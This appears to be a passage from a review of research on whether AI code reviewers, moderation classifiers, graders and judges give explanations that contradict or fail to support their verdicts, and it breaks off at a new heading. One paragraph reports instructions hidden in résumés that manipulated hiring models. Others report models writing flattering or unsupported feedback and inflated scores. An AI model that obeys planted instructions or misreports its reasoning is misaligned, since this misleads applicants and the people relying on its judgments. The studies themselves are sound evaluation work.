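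Jin and Chen's five models are no longer current, and the newer reviewers in Mahmud's study seem to contradict themselves less. Among the five models whose errors Mahmud classified in detail, GPT-4.1 mini made three false rejections that were self-contradictions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, with or without extended thinking, made none. Some of these are reasoning models, which do their analysis before they write the verdict.

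AI reviewers still sometimes accept code while giving unfavourable reasons. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 proposed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does. Fifty-five of the changes were wrong, and nearly all of these passed the project's usual tests but failed stricter ones.

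The models accepted a wrong change in 290 of 495 reviews. In 111 of those 290 reviews, the feedback named the defect that made the change wrong, and in another 64 it named part of the defect. At high effort, Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes and named the defect in 16 of them.

Early commitment is a less convincing explanation here because the reviewers could read files and run tests before giving a verdict. Many of these outputs may not be contradictions. The prompt told the models to fail a change only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model that examined the original request judged that the request didn't require the behaviour the strict test checked. A reviewer could therefore describe the defect and reasonably decide that fixing it wasn't part of the job.

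Shen and colleagues didn't establish how many of the 111 acceptances can be explained this way. They also used language models to decide whether the feedback named the defect, and no person checked those decisions. In some of Gemini's 129 contradictory acceptances in Jin and Chen, the model may likewise have described faults that it considered too minor to justify a NO.

### Explanations that agree with the verdict and are wrong

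A reviewer whose explanations match its verdicts can still often be wrong. Under the two prompts that asked for reasons, GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 1,090 correct programs. Even if all 57 of its contradictory rejections were among them, a search for contradictions would have caught only 5% of these errors. In nearly all the others, GPT-4o also claimed in its explanation that the program was faulty.

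Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the description. In 13.2%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early, and in 11.7%, it misread the description. These explanations support the verdicts, but their claims about the program are false.

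Testing the model's proposed fix catches such errors better than reading its explanation. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If both passed and behaved alike, the fix had been unnecessary, and if only the original passed, the fix had broken a working program. In either case they changed the verdict to YES. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though the models usually accepted slightly more programs that had bugs. But the method relied partly on the benchmarks' own tests, and anyone who has good tests could just run them on the original program.

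Correct rejections can also come with bad explanations. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the reviewers' explanations with the known type of each bug, such as missing logic or a wrong value, and with its symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash. GPT-4o was also one of the reviewers. When it correctly rejected a program under the fix prompt, its explanation matched the symptom at least 94.7% of the time on every benchmark, but it matched the bug type only 59.1% of the time on HumanEval, 70.8% on MBPP and 58.3% on QuixBugs. Gemini's explanations had the lowest match rate, 38.2% on QuixBugs.

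"Incorrect output" fits most bugs, so a high score for symptoms isn't very impressive. The scores for bug types may be too low. In the example Jin and Chen print, a program that counts the digits of a number should keep looping until the number reaches 0, but it stops at 12. A programmer could have repaired the code from the model's explanation, which quotes the faulty condition and gives the correct one. The explanation still counts as a mismatch because it describes the problem as missing logic, while the official label is a misused value.

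Mahmud tested more directly whether explanations identified the real defect. Two models graded the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the graders had marked as a false claim. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 84 of the 114 buggy modules but correctly explained only 47 of those rejections.

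The gap also appears in security reviews. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models and found that all of them were much better at detecting vulnerable code than at explaining what was wrong with it. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program.

A contradiction check would miss most failures of this kind. One of Mahmud's buggy modules used a reset that could act at any moment, although the specification required everything to be synchronized to the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but their explanations cited legal syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. Each explanation supported the correct verdict, but a programmer who followed it would have left the bug in place.

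## Text classifiers: low rates, and what the remaining conflicts signal

Contradictions are mostly rarer in models that researchers have trained to classify text and explain the label. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, on three tasks in moderating social media posts. HateXplain used the labels "normal", "offensive" and "hate". Latent Hate separated openly hateful posts from posts with coded hatred and posts with no hatred. Implicit Hate divided coded hatred into six kinds, such as irony and threats. The models wrote the explanation before the label.

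GPT-4o-mini checked whether each explanation supported its label, and found that more than 96% did in every test. It reported these contradiction rates:

| Task | Model | After training on its own explanations | After training on the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | T5 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| HateXplain | Llama | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Latent Hate | T5 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Latent Hate | Llama | 2.7% | 3.2% |
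| Implicit Hate | T5 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Implicit Hate | Llama | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Every contradiction rate rose when a model learned from the other model's explanations. Nghiem and colleagues put the increase at 2 to 3 percentage points, but in their table it ranges from 0.5 to 2.4. Llama's contradictions on the 1,200 HateXplain test posts rose from about 14 to about 43, which is too large a change to attribute to chance, although the smallest increase in the table could easily be due to chance.

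The cause of the increase is unclear, but some of the training examples may have been mismatched. The researchers got the explanations by giving a model the correct label and asking it to justify that label, but the models didn't always comply. In an earlier comparison with the same prompt, they returned inconsistent labels for 42 of 384 posts. The researchers don't say whether they removed such cases before training one model on the other's output.

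The checker seems good, though its test was small. One of the researchers independently labelled 150 outputs and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost every time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92 out of 1. But at the measured rates, 150 random outputs would contain only about three contradictions. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of sound explanations could pass such a test, and its false alarms would make up more than half of the average rate in the table.

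The contradictions also differ in how much they matter. In one, Llama wrote that a post used "queer" to demean people for their sexual orientation and that this met the definition of hate speech, but then concluded that the post was "normal". In another, T5 labelled a post "not hate" and its explanation said the post expressed no prejudice, but the last sentence denied that the post met the criteria for "not hate". The rest of the explanation supports the label, so this was probably a wording mistake.

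### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

Llama's mistake would pass a cruder check that only compares the label named in the explanation with the verdict, because the explanation ends by naming the same label. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to a small model they had trained to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The model gives a few reasons and then its verdict. In every output they evaluated, the explanation stated a label that matched the verdict. An explanation could still pass if all its reasons supported the opposite label.

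In a second, more demanding test, they used BERT, an older language model, to turn each rationale into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from those numbers. They deleted the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales so that the classifier couldn't just read off the answer. It still predicted 99.8% of the verdicts correctly.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used an earlier form of this test in *MentalLaMA*, on posts about mental health. They gave ChatGPT posts from ten datasets with their existing labels, and had it write out each label followed by its reasoning. They used the 105,000 explanations mainly to train their own models. For each dataset, they also trained a classifier to recover the label from the explanation. On new explanations, all ten classifiers had a weighted F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, above 93.5%. The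 researchers don't report deleting label words from the explanations.

Recovery tests can miss contradictions because the classifier learns from the same model's outputs. If a model always argued for "human" when its verdict was "AI", and the reverse, the classifier would learn the reversed pattern and score 100%, even though every explanation contradicted its verdict. Yang and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem because they also ran their classifiers on 350 explanations by human experts. The classifiers scored above 94% on nine of the ten datasets, which would be impossible if ChatGPT's explanations systematically supported the wrong labels. They scored 86.6% on the tenth, a dataset about the causes of stress, where an explanation for "school" can look much like one for "work".

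### Why agreement comes so easily

Su and colleagues' training method largely accounts for the agreement. They had GPT-5 write a rationale and a verdict for a large sample of texts, and kept 19,684 examples in which the format was right and the verdict correct. They then trained their model to minimise the average of:

loss = −[log p(rationale | text) + log p(verdict | text, rationale)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the words in the training example. The first term improves as the model learns to write rationales like GPT-5's. The second improves as it learns to predict the verdict from the text and the rationale. GPT-5 wrote each rationale to justify its verdict, so the easiest way to predict the verdict is to follow the rationale. The formula doesn't measure whether the reasons are true.

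Nghiem and colleagues trained on matched pairs too. For each post, a model wrote one explanation for the correct label and one for each wrong label. The team then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce a preferred output than a rejected one. The rejected outputs were also internally consistent, such as an argument for "normal" followed by the label "normal", so this stage taught the models which label to argue for but never penalised a contradiction. This way of making pairs works only because a model will usually write a plausible argument for whatever label the prompt names.

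A model trained like this will also tend to give reasons that match its verdict when the verdict is wrong. With the label words deleted, Su and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the detector's verdict from its rationale in 97.8% of cases where the verdict was wrong, compared with 99.9% where it was right.

The moderation models made many more errors than contradictions. Llama's best score on HateXplain was 0.64 out of 1, so roughly a third of its labels were wrong. Contradictions appeared in 1.2% of outputs. Even if all of those outputs had wrong labels, a search for contradictions would find only about 3% of the errors.

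One post called diversity a lie and dared readers to prove otherwise. Human annotators labelled it as coded hatred. One version of Llama gave the same label and supported it by explaining that the post implied diversity was harmful and so disparaged people of colour. After training on T5's explanations, Llama labelled the post "not hate" and supported that label too, explaining that the post only expressed a belief and issued a challenge.

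Even when a verdict is right, an explanation that agrees with it is weak evidence that the reasons are sound. Su and colleagues' detector correctly identified an AI-written film review and a human-written story about roommates, and gave colloquial tone as one reason for both verdicts. It also correctly identified a short cat food review as AI-written, but one of its reasons was that the review praised the taste while emphasising convenience, and the review mentions neither.

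The detector was only slightly more accurate when it wrote a rationale first (95.3%) than when it gave only a verdict (94.3%). The rationale made a larger difference before a second stage of training, which used labeled texts without example rationales. Before that stage, accuracy was 81.2% with a rationale and 71.0% without.

### Conflict as a sign of a wrong label

Ye and Durrett found that InstructGPT's answers to reading questions were wrong more often when the explanation was inconsistent. The evidence from text classifiers is less direct.

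Some of it comes from ChatGPT disagreeing with the labels in Yang and colleagues' datasets. ChatGPT agreed with more than 90% of the labels in seven of the ten datasets, but with fewer than 70% in one whose labels came from an automatic method. Agreement was also below 80% on two rather subjective tasks, detecting loneliness and identifying interpersonal risk factors. Disagreement may be more common where labels are doubtful, though two other datasets with automatic labels were among the seven. Experts reviewed the disagreements and corrected the label or the explanation, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the label was wrong.

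Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for conflict in the words that explanations mention. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labelled and explained about 100,000 texts: short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology), news stories (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB). Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. A linear classifier gives each word a fixed weight for each label and adds up the contributions of the words in a text:

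contribution = TF-IDF(word, text) × weight(word, label)

TF-IDF is a score that is high when a word is frequent in this text but rare in others. A positive contribution makes the word evidence for the label, and a negative one makes it evidence against. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side and calculated what share of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With logistic regression as the linear classifier, the averages were:

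| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned, correct label | Supporting words mentioned, wrong label | Opposing words mentioned, correct label | Opposing words mentioned, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. A second type of linear classifier produced the same pattern.

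The method can't establish whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations tend to argue against its wrong labels, because the words it uses are evidence for a different model, a linear classifier. In the detailed description of the method, the words also count as supporting or opposing the linear classifier's label, which may not be DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose a story is about a football club selling shares, and the linear classifier correctly chooses "business" while DeepSeek-R1 chooses "sports". "Coach" and "season" would be opposing words because they count against "business", but an explanation that cited them in favour of "sports" would agree with DeepSeek-R1's verdict.

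Another of Patil's experiments fits this reading. Deleting the opposing words from the news stories raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after deleting random words. The opposing words had apparently helped mislead the model, so an explanation that mentioned them may have correctly identified what led to the wrong label, without contradicting it.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a rationale can reveal a wrong label. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled teachers' remarks in maths lesson transcripts by "talk move", such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. The study used 30,300 labels with rationales, covering about 10,500 different remarks that trained educators had already labelled.

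The researchers converted each rationale into TF-IDF scores for single words and trained five types of classifier to predict whether the label was right. The best, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and was correct 81.1% of the time on lessons left out of its training data. Always guessing "right" would have been correct about 54% of the time, judging by the share of right labels that the published precision and recall imply. By the same calculation, the random forest identified about three-quarters of the wrong labels. The test covers only cases in which a model labeled a talk move as present, because the prompt required reasons only in those cases.

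Ahtisham and colleagues did not measure whether rationales conflicted with their labels. The general classifier used only the rationale's words. In a separate analysis, they counted four kinds of words. Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedges, such as "might", and more words such as "think" and "realize", while those for right labels contained more words such as "because" and "therefore". Contrast words such as "but" and "however", which might appear when a rationale turns against its label, were about equally common in both groups (p = 0.212).

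The hedges are hard to interpret too. In one example, Gemini gave a wrong label and explained that the teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because the object was floating. The "might" is part of the teacher's point about the object, but Ahtisham and colleagues treat it as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

Some conflicts may have helped the classifiers anyway. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each talk move. For "restating", which means repeating a student's words, "verbatim" in the rationale was a sign of a right label and "rephrase" a sign of a wrong one. One rationale for a wrong "restating" label described the teacher as repeating a key part while "changing the words". That describes revoicing, a different move, so the rationale contradicts the label and points to the error. Ahtisham and colleagues don't report how many wrong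 labels came with such conflicts.

### Hiring and lending

Contradictions would matter more in decisions about jobs and loans, where few studies seem to have measured how often they occur. US lenders, for example, must give specific reasons when they refuse consumer credit. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained Qwen3-4B to decide mortgage applications. The model writes its reasoning, then an explanation, then the decision. The reward for correctness depends only on the decision, so it doesn't directly penalise an explanation that supports refusal when the decision is to approve.

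Training raised the model's F1 score on the decisions from 0.723 to 0.897. Loan professionals also rated its explanations higher than the untrained model's on several qualities, including appropriateness to the decision. That suggests the explanations usually fit the decisions, but an average rating can't show how many contradicted them.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found that decisions and justifications often diverged. Its summary of the result gives no figure for "often", so it is hard to compare with the rates for toxic posts. The study also examined attempts to manipulate the models, such as instructions hidden in a résumé. Successful attacks could make the decision, the assessment of the candidate's qualifications and the stated reasons inconsistent with one another. Such inconsistencies could also appear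 when the decision stayed the same, so an employer that looked only for changed decisions would miss some of the effects of tampering.

An explanation can also agree with a refusal and still mislead the applicant. Suppose the credit union refuses the courier because of both his missed payments and the court judgment, but the explanation mentions only the missed payments. That reason is true and supports the refusal, but catching up on the payments wouldn't get him the loan.

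*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models judge 2,800 explanations, from 20 models, of refusals that had several grounds. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but these ratings were a poor guide to whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. When an explanation that would work was compared with one that wouldn't, the one that would work got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. When one judge, GPT-6 Luna, was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would succeed, its figure rose to 97%.

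## Graders and judges whose score does not follow from their comments

Most verdicts so far have been one of a few labels, so a reader could usually tell which one a rationale supported. Scores are harder to check because a comment usually suggests whether the score should be high or low, but not the exact number. If a grader writes that an essay is well organised but thinly sourced, a mark of 0 or 10 out of 10 would be strange, but anything from 5 to 8 might be reasonable.

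*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an extreme example from a Thai bar exam. A candidate reached an acceptable conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One human examiner gave the answer 1.0 for this reason. Another remarked that the provision was "implicit but not named" and gave 7.0. Claude Opus 4.6 called the missing provision decisive, as the first examiner had, but gave 5.5. All three graders noticed the omission but disagreed about how much it should lower the score. A checker can't settle that disagreement without a marking scheme that specifies the deduction.

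*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses separate checking instructions for true-or-false verdicts and for scores from 0 to 10. A 0 should come with an explanation that the answer doesn't meaningfully satisfy the criterion, and a 10 with an explanation that it fully does. For scores in between, the checker must allow small variations and flag an explanation only if it describes a "materially different" degree of satisfaction. That seems sensible, but two checkers could draw the line in different places and report different contradiction rates for the same outputs. The checker must also flag explanations that are too vague to justify the score, so the contradiction rate would include unsupported verdicts.

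Some comments do imply a specific score, because they borrow the wording of the scale. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared model-written assessments of academic papers with human reviews. The scale defines a score of 4 as "world-leading" and 3 as "internationally excellent". These terms were common in the models' comments and absent from the human ones. A comment that calls a paper's rigour "internationally excellent" almost states a score of 3. A checker can easily confirm that the comment matches the score, but this is little evidence that the rest of the comment justifies it.

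### Naming the error and still giving a high mark

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as graders on 224 answers that high-school students had written in real maths exams. The models had a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme, and they wrote their analysis before the score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the expert on 37.9% of the answers and differed by two or more points on 26.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 differed by that much on 48.7%. The marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two points.

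In some cases Gemini 3 Pro identified the student's key mistake and still gave a high mark. One question asked students to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and increasing intervals, and prove an inequality about it. A student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so the rest of the answer was about the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. In another case, Gemini identified that a student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the pattern, and had then summed a series incorrectly. It gave that answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

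Mao and colleagues conclude that in these cases the models have less trouble detecting errors than converting them into marks. The comment and the score therefore don't obviously conflict by the model's own marking standard. On the sequence question, Gemini's comment gives 6 of 7 marks for the first part and 4 of 7 for the second, which matches its total of 10. On the trigonometric question, Gemini explains that it gave partial credit for later steps because their logic remained valid. Under the official scheme, that error invalidates the later proof, so the same comment supports a much lower mark. Whether such an output contradicts itself depends on which rule the checker applies, as it did with the courier's missed payments.

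How often a model's score fails to follow from its comments is unknown. Mao and colleagues print four cases in which Gemini and the expert disagreed widely, and Gemini names the key error in two of them. In a third, Gemini treated a fragment of a solution as complete and gave 7 marks where the expert gave 1, so its comment fits its score and both are wrong. They also sorted all 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by two or more points according to the source of the disagreement. In 26 it was how severely to punish a mistake, in 20 it was gaps in the student's logic, and in 18 it was missing or unusual working. These categories don't record whether Gemini's comment mentioned the problem.

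Even when shown how an expert had marked two other answers to the same problem, Qwen and Gemini still matched the expert's mark less than 40% of the time. Adding a verification step to the prompt raised Gemini's share of large misses from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### Reversal and softening

A *reversal* is a comment that contradicts the score by fitting the opposite end of the scale, such as praise for excellent work beside a failing mark. *Softening* means giving a comment that is only milder than the score, such as a lukewarm remark beside a failing mark. This usually isn't a contradiction, because a lukewarm remark is not a reason to give a good mark, though it may not be enough to justify the bad one.

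Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, measured both. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B, a model that takes sound as input, to assess Mandarin speakers reading English aloud. The model labels the accuracy, fluency and rhythm of the sentence on a five-step scale from "Excellent" to "Worst", then labels each word and each speech sound, and writes its rationale last. A second model classified the tone of each rationale as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers compared the tone with the accuracy label for the sentence, first using the model's own label and then the human raters' label:

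| Accuracy label | Negative rationale | Neutral rationale | Positive rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, from the model | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Neutral, from the model | 10.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Positive, from the model | 0.0% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| Negative, from human raters | 44.5% | 47.4% | 8.0% |
| Neutral, from human raters | 26.3% | 52.6% | 21.1% |
| Positive, from human raters | 2.1% | 18.0% | 79.9% |

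The model's rationales almost never expressed the opposite of its own labels, but about one in eight negative labels came with a neutral rationale. The rationales weren't generally more positive than the labels, since neutral labels sometimes came with negative rationales but never with positive ones, and some positive labels came with only neutral remarks.

Softening is much more common when the rationales are compared with the human labels instead of the model's own. Nearly half of the speech that people rated as bad received a neutral rationale. Most of this softening was probably already in the model's labels, because its rationales nearly always matched them. When bad speech received a neutral rationale, the model had usually labelled it neutral too, so the rationale and the verdict agreed but were both too generous.

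Tone is a crude measure of support, and the details of the rationales matched the labels less well. Remarks about accuracy, fluency or rhythm correlated strongly with the model's own labels (0.84 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.50 for remarks about particular words and 0.20 for remarks about individual speech sounds. One rationale placed a pronunciation error in the "second letter" of "troops", which suggests that the model was working from the spelling instead of the sound. Parikh and colleagues treat these figures as approximate because few rationales went into such detail and a model extracted the remarks.

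Other graders keep a positive tone whatever the quality of the answer. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026), feedback from three commercial models on 3,041 student answers to computer science questions was uniformly positive, while human feedback varied in severity. A checker that looked only at tone would flag most of the models' low marks as reversals, although these models may simply write all their feedback in a friendly tone.

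### Kind comments from human reviewers

People also write positive comments alongside low scores. For *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) collected the reviews of about 30,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2025. Wen used a list of positive and negative words to measure the sentiment of comments on matters such as experiments, originality and writing. Comments on rejected papers were positive on average in all six groups of topics. The reviewers' scores predicted the final decision with 91% accuracy, and their comments with at most 81%.

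Wen attributes the difference to politeness. On this account, reviewers soften their criticism with praise to spare the authors' feelings and convey the rejection through the score. An author or model reading only the text would then get too favourable an impression.

This is plausible, but Wen didn't test it against other explanations. Reviewers fill in sections on both strengths and weaknesses, so even a blunt reviewer will usually write something positive. Wen also grouped the comments by the conference's decision rather than by each reviewer's score, so some of the praise for rejected papers must come from reviewers who wanted to accept them. This matters most for what Wen calls hard cases, papers whose average score was close to the threshold. Typically, most of their reviewers were fairly positive and one gave a very low score. The positive reviewers' comments agreed with their own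 scores, but the committee sided with the critic.

Different methods also partly explain the ten-point gap in accuracy. The 91% came from a small model that Wen trained on past decisions, while the 81% came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. Gemini predicted 84% of decisions correctly from the scores alone, only three points more than from the text. GPT-5 predicted 86% correctly from the scores and 78% from the text.

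A review can praise a paper's clear writing and original idea and still reject it, without contradicting itself, because the main experiment has no control group. It would contradict itself if it rejected the paper but concluded that the paper was ready to publish. Human reviews provide a baseline for comparison. If a checker flags 30% of a model's reviews and 30% of human reviews as contradictory, it has probably found a convention of reviewing rather than a fault in the model.

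### Reviews in which the text and the rating are both too positive

Politeness would produce kind text beside a low score. In many model-written reviews, the score is high too. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which the conference accepted 21. They compared the scores with those of the human reviewers and searched the text for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution":

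| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted papers' average minus rejected papers' | Reviews with phrases of strong praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 1.53 | 44 of 192 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 0.09 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

On the scale that ICLR used until 2025, 6 meant marginal acceptance and 8 meant acceptance. Llama gave accepted and rejected papers practically the same score, around 8, and nearly always added strong praise. Its text and ratings agree, so a search for contradictions would probably find few problems, even though the reviews are almost useless for choosing papers. The phrase counts somewhat exaggerate the difference between the models and human reviewers, because the models' reviews were four to eight times as long, which made any given phrase more likely to appear.

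GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, and covered 46% of the human concerns that the researchers' classifier rated as essential, but their average score was 6.8. When marking the maths exams, Gemini similarly found faults but took off few marks for them. Fichtl and colleagues didn't check whether each score followed from its review. The number of concerns can't settle that, because a high score is compatible with 36 requests for small clarifications but not with one fatal flaw.

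Other evidence on generosity is mixed. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully model-written reviews scored papers of every quality higher than human reviews did, and that their scores barely rose as the papers got better. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered 300 ICLR papers, found that all three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones. Gemini was generous, while the OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers much as human reviewers did.

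### Testing whether a comparison adds up to the choice

Many judges choose between two answers instead of giving a score. Their rationales often favour one answer on some criteria and the other on the rest, so a checker needs a rule for combining these preferences. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides one as part of DECERT, a method for training judges.

The rule starts from a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. For coding and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. For each criterion it discusses, the judge writes observations about answers A and B and names a winner or a tie. The method then checks these claims and gives each criterion a range of possible values between −1 and 1, where positive values favour A. A verified conclusion narrows the range, and a verified tie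 sets it to 0. If the rationale doesn't settle a criterion, the range stays at −1 to 1.

The last step is to find the least support that the verdict could have if every criterion took some value within its range:

least support = v × sum of (weight × midpoint) − sum of (weight × half the width)

Here v is 1 if the verdict is A and −1 if it is B. The first sum compares A and B using the midpoint of each range, and the second subtracts everything the rationale leaves open. If the result is above zero, the verdict follows from the rationale even on the least favourable reading.

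Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3. The rationale puts correctness between −1 and −0.5, which favours B, and style between 0.5 and 1, which favours A. The least support for A comes from the lower end of both ranges, and the least support for B from the upper end:

least support for A = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55

least support for B = −[0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1] = 0.05

The rationale therefore narrowly supports B, and the output would contradict itself if the judge had chosen A. This result depends on the weights. With 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for style, the least support for B would be −0.1, and the rationale wouldn't establish either verdict.

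A low value for the judge's verdict doesn't by itself prove a contradiction. Suppose the rationale contained the same remarks about style but none about correctness. The least support for A would again be −0.55, because the missing criterion could count fully against A. But the least support for B would be −1, so the rationale wouldn't support B either, and a verdict of A would be unsupported. To tell the cases apart, a checker has to calculate the least support for both verdicts. Sun and colleagues calculate it only for the judge's verdict, which is enough for their purpose, ranking rationales by quality.

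DECERT's support score was tested on 2,000 judgments by reversing the final choice and leaving the rationale unchanged. The score, which is the least support rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.05 in 95.5% of cases. A separate score for whether the rationale's claims were sound fell in only 1.0% of them, so checking the facts in a rationale can't replace checking whether they lead to the verdict. These contradictions were easy to detect, because most of the rationales presumably argued for the original choice. The test also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the support score alone. DECERT combines it with the soundness score and a third score for covering the important issues. Adding a truthful remark in favour of the losing answer lowered the combined score in 16.5% of cases, although such a concession isn't a fault.

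Sun and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to prefer well-supported judgments. The share of individual reasons whose conclusion didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% before training to 3.3% after. The share that claimed one answer was more correct without giving any evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

The 21.5% counts faulty steps inside individual reasons, not contradictions. A judge can make such a step while the rationale as a whole still favours the answer it chose. The improvement does suggest that training can make a judge's arguments more coherent. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. Llama's rationale reflected the change 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. The researchers note that these results do not show whether the rationales are faithful.

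### Right choices with poor critiques

Like the code reviewers' explanations, a judge's rationale can support the right choice and still be a bad argument for it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while answer B makes a conversion error and gives about 5 minutes. Two judgments chose A. The first identified the error, but the second called "about 5 minutes" factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation. Both got a perfect support score because the conclusions in each favoured A, but the first scored 0.94 for soundness and the second scored 0.23.

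In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which describes the RM-NLHF method, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models often choose the better of two answers but give a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26.1% of the cases where it chose the better answer, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, called both factually correct, and chose A for its better structure. A was the right choice, but the human critic had preferred it because B contained historical errors. The model's critique supports its verdict, so this isn't a contradiction.

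A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so a right choice is weak evidence of a good critique. In the same study, wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. On maths problems, which have many possible answers, the study found that models very rarely reached the right answer through faulty working.

The percentages depend on what counts as flawed. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with a human-written one, so a model that gave different but valid reasons could score badly. Depending on the scoring formula, this method agreed with hand labels on 39 to 46 of 49 critiques. When they asked Gemini directly whether each critique was correct, its answers matched the hand labels on 36.

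In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which introduced RationaleRM, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across 19 models. They split human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them each model also listed. Even the best models listed only about 40%. The models o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate in their choices, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones almost 50% less often.

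In one case, o3 and o3-mini had to choose between two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both correctly chose B. o3 gave two of the four reasons on the human list, that A broke the limit and that it never named the game. o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its statement that the ads were under 100 characters, but did not check their length. Its reasons were shallow and matched none of the four human points, but they all favoured the answer it chose. The human list included a point against B, which had left out the idea of playing in advance.

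Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained judges. Rewarding only the right choice lowered the match with human reasons from 25.1% to 21.1%, while rewarding a right choice in proportion to the quality of its reasons raised it to 37.2%. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give choices that were inconsistent with its reasoning, since its reward no longer depended on the choice.

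## Training that rewards only the answer

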